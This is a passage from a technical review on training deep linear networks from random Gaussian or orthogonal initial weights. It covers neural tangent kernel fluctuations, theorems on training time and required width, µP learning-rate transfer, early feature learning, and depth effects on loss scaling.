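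The assumptions of squared error, small steps and whitened inputs do not depend on how the weights are drawn. Independent Gaussian weights violate the other two assumptions, alignment and equal layer strengths. Each layer's singular directions are unrelated to the data and to those of neighbouring layers, so the modes are mixed from the start. The network's initial response along any mode is as likely to be negative as positive. The layers also differ in strength within each mode, because the singular values of a Gaussian matrix are spread out even at infinite width.

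Dominé and colleagues argue that wide Gaussian networks nearly satisfy the weaker condition, because each entry of the conserved matrix approaches the corresponding entry of a multiple of the identity. But the matrix as a whole does not approach a multiple of the identity. With $C_W=1$ and all widths equal to 1,000, a typical off-diagonal entry is only about 0.045, but because each row has 1,000 entries, the eigenvalues have a root-mean-square size of about 1.4. This is larger than the mean squared singular value of a single layer, which is 1, and widening the network does not reduce it.

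Scaling down the starting weights brings the layers closer to balance as the modes grow. If every weight is a tenth of its usual size, the conserved differences are a hundred times smaller. The exact curves therefore apply best to Gaussian weights when the starting scale is small, which is also when the plateau in a deep network is longest. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* avoids the balance condition by deriving explicit solutions for general Gaussian starting weights in several limiting regimes, but its model includes linear networks only in the two-layer case.

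## Training from random starting weights

Independent Gaussian weights do not meet the conditions under which the exact learning curves hold. Their statistics still determine the first gradient, but analysing later steps requires other methods. Several theorems bound the training time in terms of depth and width, and theories of very wide networks describe how training proceeds.

### The first gradient

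Take a network with one output, $C_W=1$ and a single training input $x$ with target $y$. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to the matrix of layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial W^{(\ell)}}=\big(z^{(L)}-y\big)\,b_\ell\,\big(z^{(\ell-1)}\big)^T,\qquad b_\ell=\big(W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(\ell+1)}\big)^T .$$

The signal $z^{(\ell-1)}$ depends on all the earlier matrices, and $b_\ell$ depends on all the later ones. Apart from the error, the gradient for each matrix therefore depends on every matrix except that one.

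The squared length of $b_\ell$ gains one chi-squared factor per hidden layer on the way back from the output, as a forward signal's does on the way up. The squared size of $b_\ell(z^{(\ell-1)})^T$ is $|b_\ell|^2\,|z^{(\ell-1)}|^2$. The earlier matrices contribute the factors for hidden layers 1 to $\ell-1$, and the later ones contribute those for layers $\ell$ to $L-1$. For every choice of $\ell$, the result has the same distribution as its average multiplied by

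$$\prod_{k=1}^{L-1}\frac{Q_k}{n_k}.$$

The random variance $S$ of the output contains the same product, so the squared size of the first gradient varies between networks exactly as $S$ does. It has a relative variance of $(1+2/n)^{L-1}-1$ and a typical value of about $e^{-r}$ times its average. In the running example, its standard deviation is 44 per cent of its average. With 100 weight matrices and ten neurons per hidden layer, its typical value is about 0.00004 times its average.

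The error $z^{(L)}-y$ also depends on the weights, but it is close to $-y$ when the output starts much smaller than the target. For nonlinear networks of any width, Caesar shows that if the gradient at the output points in a random direction, the squared length of the backpropagated gradient varies between networks in the same way as the squared distance between two nearby inputs. The gradient of a real classification loss on MNIST followed the same random walk to within measurement error.

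### The tangent kernel at finite depth and width

The neural tangent kernel combines the gradients for two inputs. For a network with output $f$ and weights $\theta_p$, it is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

A small gradient step on input $x'$, where the error is $e$, changes the output for $x$ by $-\eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,e$, with $\eta$ the learning rate. If the kernel never changed, its starting value would determine the whole course of training. For a linear network with one output,

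$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|b_\ell|^2\;z^{(\ell-1)}\!\cdot z'^{(\ell-1)} .$$

Suppose the input is as wide as the hidden layers. Then each layer contributes $|x|^2$ to $\Theta(x,x)$ on average, and the kernel averages $L|x|^2$. Its variation is smaller than that of a single layer's term, because the terms for two layers leave out different matrices and so vary together only in part. Averaging over those two matrices first shows how far they do. For large depth and width, the product of the terms for layers $\ell$ and $\ell'$ averages $\tfrac13e^{2r}(1+2e^{-3s})$ times the squared mean, where $s=|\ell-\ell'|/n$. Averaging over all pairs of layers then gives

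$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]^2}\to e^{2r}\left[\frac13+\frac{4\,(3r-1+e^{-3r})}{27\,r^2}\right].$$

For small $r$ this is about $1+4r/3$. In the running example, the kernel's standard deviation is 35 per cent of its mean, calculated from the exact finite sum. At $r=1$ the limit formula gives 190 per cent.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that for ReLU networks the same ratio lies between two constant multiples of $e^{5r}$. This holds for Gaussian weights and for many other symmetric distributions. The 5 comes from the factor of $1+5/n$ per ReLU layer, which *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) also derives. Hanin and Nica do not specify the constants, so their theorem gives how fast the variation grows but not how large it is in a particular network.

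They also calculate how much the kernel changes in one gradient step on $x$. Relative to the kernel and per unit of learning rate, the average change is of order

$$\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5r}.$$

At fixed depth, the relative change in the neural tangent kernel during the first training step vanishes as the width grows, so the kernel freezes. If the depth, the width and the input dimension $n_0$ all grow in proportion, the change does not vanish. Hanin and Nica take this as a sign that deep and wide networks can learn features even in the lazy regime, and conjecture that the useful range is a small but nonzero ratio $r$ of depth to width. Their proof covers only the first step, on a single input. Roberts and Yaida expand in powers of $1/n$ and find that finite width changes the predictions of the fully trained network by a relative amount of order $L/n$.

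### Exponential training time at width one

With one neuron per layer, a network of depth $L$ multiplies its input by $w_Lw_{L-1}\cdots w_1$. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proves that, except with probability exponentially small in $L$, gradient descent on such a network needs at least $e^{cL}$ steps to come within a fixed distance of the minimum loss, where $c$ is a positive constant. The theorem covers initial weights drawn from a Gaussian or uniform distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and losses such as the squared error with input 1 and target $-1$. The bound holds even if the learning rate is exponentially large.

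Training is slow because the product of the weights is typically much smaller than its mean square suggests. The product of 50 standard Gaussian weights has a mean square of 1, but its mean absolute value is about $10^{-5}$ and its typical absolute value is about $10^{-14}$. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it starts exponentially small in the depth. Most of the proof shows that the gradient stays exponentially small throughout a region around the starting point. Gradient descent therefore needs exponentially many steps to leave that region. Poor local minima do not cause the slowness, because every local minimum is global when the loss is a convex function of the product.

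Starting every weight close to 1 gives large gradients at first, but training still takes exponential time if the target is $-1$. All the weights shrink until their product is tiny, and training is then very slow until one of them changes sign. Shamir also proves that the exponential bound is nearly tight for the squared error. Under mild conditions on the starting weights, training succeeds within a number of steps exponential in $L$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

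Shamir also trained wider linear networks, made of 2 to 8 layers of $25\times25$ matrices, to produce minus the identity matrix. The results suggested that the exponential dependence on depth can occur in wider networks too. However, this task is unusually hard because the target has a negative determinant in 25 dimensions, so a network that starts near the identity must pass through a singular matrix to reach it.

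### How much width is enough

Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove that width can remove the exponential dependence. Let $R$ be the rank of the input data, $d$ the number of outputs and $\kappa$ the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. Up to logarithmic factors, and for targets of moderate size, their theorem requires a width of at least a constant times

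$$L\,R\,\kappa^3 d .$$

With high probability, gradient descent from Gaussian weights at $C_W=1$ then converges to the minimum loss. The largest learning rate the theorem allows is proportional to $1/L$, and at that rate each step multiplies the excess loss by at most $1-1/(12\kappa)$. If $\kappa=10$, about 1,650 steps are enough to reduce the excess loss by a factor of a million at any depth. One-layer linear regression needs a number of steps of the same order.

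The proof follows the network's outputs on all the training inputs. Their errors shrink at rates given by the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, so Du and Hu have to show that those eigenvalues stay within constant factors of $L$ times the eigenvalues of the data. This requires every partial product of the matrices to nearly preserve the length of every combination of inputs. The free log-normal law gives a good idea of the width needed, because the spread of the eigenvalues depends on depth times the number of inputs, divided by width. The theorem's required width also contains $LR$, but its constant is unspecified, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how wide a particular network needs to be.

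Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, show that Gaussian weights need a width that grows almost in proportion to depth. Suppose every width in a network of depth $L$, including those of the input and output, is at most of order $L^{1-\gamma}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 0.9, the loss stays within 20 per cent of the loss of a network that always outputs zero for at least $e^{cL^\gamma}$ steps. If the widths are exactly of this order, the depth-to-width ratio $r$ equals $L^\gamma$ up to a constant, so the training time is at least exponential in $r$.

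At $C_W=1$, the chi-squared factors keep the root-mean-square length of a signal constant but multiply its average length by about $1-1/(4n)$ per layer. With high probability, the product of the matrices over any stretch of at least a tenth of the layers is therefore exponentially small for every input direction at once. Each gradient contains at least one such product, so the gradients start out tiny. As at width one, they also stay tiny in a neighbourhood of the start, and leaving it takes exponentially many steps.

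For orthogonal weights, Hu and colleagues prove convergence at a width that does not depend on depth. The theorem requires the width to be at least the input dimension and above a threshold that depends on the data and the number of outputs. The table compares the four theorems, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss at which training stops.

| Theorem | Starting weights | Width | Number of steps |
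|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir | Gaussian or uniform | 1 | at least exponential in $L$ |
| Hu and colleagues | Gaussian | at most of order $L^{1-\gamma}$ | at least exponential in $L^\gamma$ |
| Du and Hu | Gaussian | at least of order $L$, times data factors | of order $\kappa\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Hu and colleagues | orthogonal | at least a bound independent of $L$ | of order $\kappa\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ |

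For Gaussian weights, the convergence result requires $r$ to be below a small constant that depends on the data, and the exponential lower bound applies when $r$ grows without limit. Neither result covers a network with $r=1$.

Hu and colleagues trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700 on 16 random inputs of dimension 1,024. With Gaussian weights, the boundary between networks that learned and those that did not lay at a roughly constant ratio of depth to width. With orthogonal weights, it lay at about the same width for every depth. Some of the orthogonal networks learned even though all were narrower than the input and therefore not covered by the theorem for orthogonal weights, so the theorem's condition on the width is probably stricter than necessary.

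### Orthogonal weights as a test of the mechanism

If variation between networks makes deep Gaussian networks hard to train, removing it should help. Orthogonal matrices remove it completely in a linear network because they preserve the signal's length exactly. The fourth-moment factor is then $G_4 = \frac{n}{n+2}(G_2)^2$ at every depth. Day and colleagues extend this to all orders with $G_{2m} = \frac{n^m}{n(n+2)\cdots(n+2m-2)}(G_2)^m$, where the coefficient of $(G_2)^m$ also does not change with depth.

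The tangent kernel also stops varying. In a square orthogonal network with one output, every $b_\ell$ has length 1 and every layer preserves the inner product of two signals, so $\Theta(x,x')=L\,x\cdot x'$ in every network, at any width. The first small step changes the outputs exactly as it would in a one-layer model with $L$ times the learning rate.

Orthogonal initialisation can fail at width one. Shamir points out that each weight is then $1$ or $-1$, so the product has the wrong sign in half of all networks. In those networks, training with small steps shrinks all the weights together towards zero, and the product never reaches the target. A perfectly regular tangent kernel at the start is therefore not enough to guarantee convergence, and the theorem of Hu and colleagues needs its condition on the width.

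In 2013, Saxe and colleagues compared independent random weights with orthogonal weights in linear networks trained on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and up to 99 weight matrices. Learning time grew with depth when the weights were independent and scaled to preserve the size of the gradient, but not when they were orthogonal. The curve of learning time against depth for orthogonal weights was indistinguishable from that of pretrained networks. The gap between independent and orthogonal weights was modest at around six layers, a common depth in practice at the time.

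The depth-to-width ratio in these experiments never exceeded about 0.1. At that ratio a typical signal loses only about 5 per cent of its length, so this loss cannot explain much of the slowdown. Saxe and colleagues attributed the slowdown to the unequal singular values of the weight product, because errors that point along the strongly shrunk directions barely reach the early layers. They proposed a better condition for fast learning, called dynamical isometry, in which as many singular values as possible stay close to a common value.

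Orthogonal weights remove the variation between networks and also make all the singular values equal, so comparing them with Gaussian weights does not separate the two effects. MNIST images vary in hundreds of directions, so depth times the number of directions divided by width can be far above 1 even when $r$ is 0.1. For such data, the statistics of a single input predict the training time poorly.

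In nonlinear networks, orthogonal weights suppress the variation for only some activation functions. Day and colleagues show that with tanh and orthogonal weights, the fourth cumulant, relative to the squared variance, settles near $-2/n$. They also measured the statistics of the tangent kernel and its changes, which levelled off at a depth of about 20 with orthogonal weights but kept growing with Gaussian ones. With ReLU, the relative fourth cumulant still grows by $3/n$ per layer with orthogonal weights, compared with $5/n$ with Gaussian ones. Orthogonal weights improved training in tanh networks whose depth was comparable to their width but made no qualitative difference in ReLU networks, as one would expect if accumulated variation is the problem. Caesar similarly finds that finite width shifts the edge of chaos for tanh about four times less with orthogonal weights than with Gaussian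 ones.

### Learning rates that work at every width

The theorems bound the training time. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, calculate the loss at each step, which the theorems do not give, for very large networks with Gaussian weights. They let the width, input dimension and number of training examples go to infinity in fixed proportions, while the depth and number of steps stay fixed. In this limit the entries of each layer's signal become statistically independent. A closed set of equations describes how strongly the signals at different steps are correlated and how they respond to small disturbances.

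The equations separate two variances in the test loss, one caused by the random starting weights and the other by the limited data. Averaging the predictions of many networks, each with its own starting weights and training set, would remove both. A bias would remain, which also depends on the width and the amount of data.

How width affects training depends on how the output is scaled. With the scaling used so far, a gradient step changes the hidden signals less as the width increases. The alternative, mean-field or maximal-update scaling (µP), divides the output by a further factor proportional to the square root of the width and raises the learning rate to match, so the change per step stays the same at every width.

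Bordelon and Pehlevan compared networks whose widths ranged from a quarter of the input dimension to five times it. With µP, wider networks learned faster, and nearly the same learning rate was best at every width, so a rate tuned on a small network could be reused on a large one. With the standard scaling, the best learning rate increased with width, and at a fixed learning rate wider networks could train more slowly. The same theory covers residual networks with branches scaled by $1/\sqrt L$, whose best learning rate also carries over between depths.

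Because the depth is fixed in this limit, the depth-to-width ratio $L/n$ goes to zero. The theory describes training for many steps but leaves out the variation between networks that grows with $L/n$.

### What one step changes in the hidden layers

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate explicitly what a network with µP scaling learns in its first step. Let $K$ be the matrix of input overlaps for $m$ training examples and $y$ the list of their targets. Before training, every layer of an infinitely wide network has the overlap matrix $K$. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, layer $\ell$ has

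$$\Phi^{(\ell)}=K+\frac{\eta^2}{m^2}\,\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}\;K\,y\,y^{T}K .$$

The added term has rank one and depends on how the inputs correlate with the targets. Its coefficient is 1 in layer 1, 55 in layer 5 and 385 in layer 10.

This cubic growth comes from the singular values of the Gaussian products. Each updated matrix up to layer $\ell$ contributes one change to that layer's signal. This change contains a gradient that has passed backwards and then forwards through the matrices above the updated one, so their large singular values stretch it twice. Relative to the change from the nearest matrix, the squared lengths of the $\ell$ changes are $1,2,\dots,\ell$, and the inner product of any two equals the smaller of their squared lengths. Summing over all pairs gives $\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/6$. With orthogonal weights, every term in this sum would be 1 and the total would be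 $\ell^2$, or 100 in layer 10. The uneven singular values of Gaussian weights therefore enlarge the first change in the features, although they slow later training.

A larger change in the features does not necessarily improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin fit ridge regression to the updated features and find that the update multiplies every prediction by the same number, which is at least 1. This can offset some of the shrinkage that ridge regression causes, but it also amplifies noise. When the input dimension $D$ is large, the effect is negligible unless $\eta^2\ell^3$ is comparable to $D$.

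When inputs vary more along one direction than along all the others, the correction can beat the best ridge regression on the original features if the variance along that direction is large enough and the direction is sufficiently aligned with the target. For example, if there are a fifth as many examples as input dimensions and the variance along the special direction is 11 times that along the others, the advantage is certain when the squared alignment divided by the noise variance is between 0.13 and 0.48. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or the special direction is unrelated to the target, no step size or ridge penalty gives an advantage.

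A similar structure appears later in training. In *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) describe the hidden weights of deep linear networks trained in the feature-learning regime as random matrices with a few strong directions added, known as spiked random matrices.

### Very small starts and the benefit of depth

If the starting weights are very small, the network begins near the saddle at zero and must first escape it. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, study random Gaussian weights with $C_W=s^2$ in a network with one output, a fixed depth $L$, and hidden widths proportional to the input dimension. They prove that, up to constant factors, the escape time is $\ln(1/s)$ for two layers and $s^{-(L-2)}$ for three or more. With $s=0.1$, it is of order 10 for three layers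 and 1,000 for five. The aligned networks gave the same dependence on the starting scale, so the lack of alignment matters little for the length of the plateau.

For networks with several outputs, Jacot and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that training from extremely small random weights goes from saddle to saddle. The overall matrix would stay close to rank one for a while, then close to rank two, and so on until it fits the data. They proved this only for the path from the first saddle to the second.

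Once the network has escaped, greater depth can speed up learning. Watanabe and colleagues study data in which the variance along the $i$-th input direction is proportional to $i^{-a}$ and the target's coefficient in that direction is proportional to $i^{-b}$. The difficulty of the task depends on

$$p=\frac{a+2b-1}{a}.$$

A small $p$ means that much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs vary little. The loss falls as a steeper power of time in deeper networks when $p<1$, but depth does not change the power when $p>1$.

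The reason is that the overall matrix keeps growing while the network learns a hard task. Define a rescaled time $\tau$ that runs faster than ordinary time $t$ by a factor of $|\theta|^{2(L-1)/L}$, where $\theta$ is the overall weight vector. In this time the loss falls like $\tau^{-p}$ at every depth. For $p<1$ the squared length $|\theta|^2$ grows like $\tau^{1-p}$, so $\tau$ itself grows faster than $t$. Converting back to ordinary time gives

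$$\text{loss}\propto t^{-pL/(1+(L-1)p)} .$$

| Layers | Power of $1/t$ for $p=0.5$ | Increase in time for a tenfold lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 times |
| 2 | 0.67 | 32 times |
| 4 | 0.80 | 18 times |
| many | approaches 1 | approaches 10 times |

This contradicts Bordelon and Pehlevan, who predicted the same power at every depth. According to Watanabe and colleagues, Bordelon and Pehlevan applied to deeper networks a relation between the kernel and the size of the layers that holds only for two layers, though they add that the two analyses concern different settings. Watanabe and colleagues also found a similar dependence on depth in experiments on a task derived from images and on ReLU networks.

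The proof requires very small starting weights and counts time from the end of the plateau. Watanabe and colleagues argue that the same powers hold for weights of ordinary size, although they can appear later when the dimensions are finite. The gain is also measured in gradient-flow time, which assumes an infinitely small learning rate. As the overall matrix grows, the curvature of the loss grows by about the same factor as the speed of learning, so the largest stable learning rate falls accordingly. A network trained at that limit would take a number of steps proportional to $\tau$, so its loss would fall as the same power of the number of steps at every depth.

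### When the starting distribution becomes a prior

In Bayesian learning, the Gaussian starting distribution matters throughout because it is the prior. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solve this case for networks that fit the training data exactly, in the limit where the number of examples $P$ and the width $n$ go to infinity with $\alpha=P/n$ fixed. They average over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and each average multiplies the kernel of the layers below by a single number $u$.

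For $C_W=1$, $H$ hidden layers and $\alpha<1$, this number satisfies

$$1-u=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{u^{H}}\Big),$$

where $\rho=y^TK^{-1}y/P$ compares the size of the targets with what a random network would produce. If they match, $\rho=1$ and $u=1$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and targets whose mean square is four times too large, the total factor $u^H$ is 1.7 for one hidden layer and 2.6 for four, and it approaches 4 as the number of hidden layers increases. Deeper networks therefore adapt their scale to the data more completely. The factor cancels from the average prediction when the network fits the data exactly, and changes only its uncertainty.

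The log-normal limit explains why depth helps here. Across random networks, the logarithm of the squared scale has variance $2r$, so shifting it by $\delta$ lowers the log-probability under the prior by about $\delta^2/(4r)$. The benefit of matching the scale of $P$ targets is proportional to $P$, so depth becomes important once $Pr$ is of order 1, even if $r$ is tiny. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, by Hanin and Zlokapa, identifies the same combination, $PL/n$, as the network's effective depth after conditioning on the data. In later work from 2024, mentioned by Bordelon and Pehlevan, Hanin and Zlokapa keep this combination fixed to study networks with a weak, depth-dependent nonlinearity.
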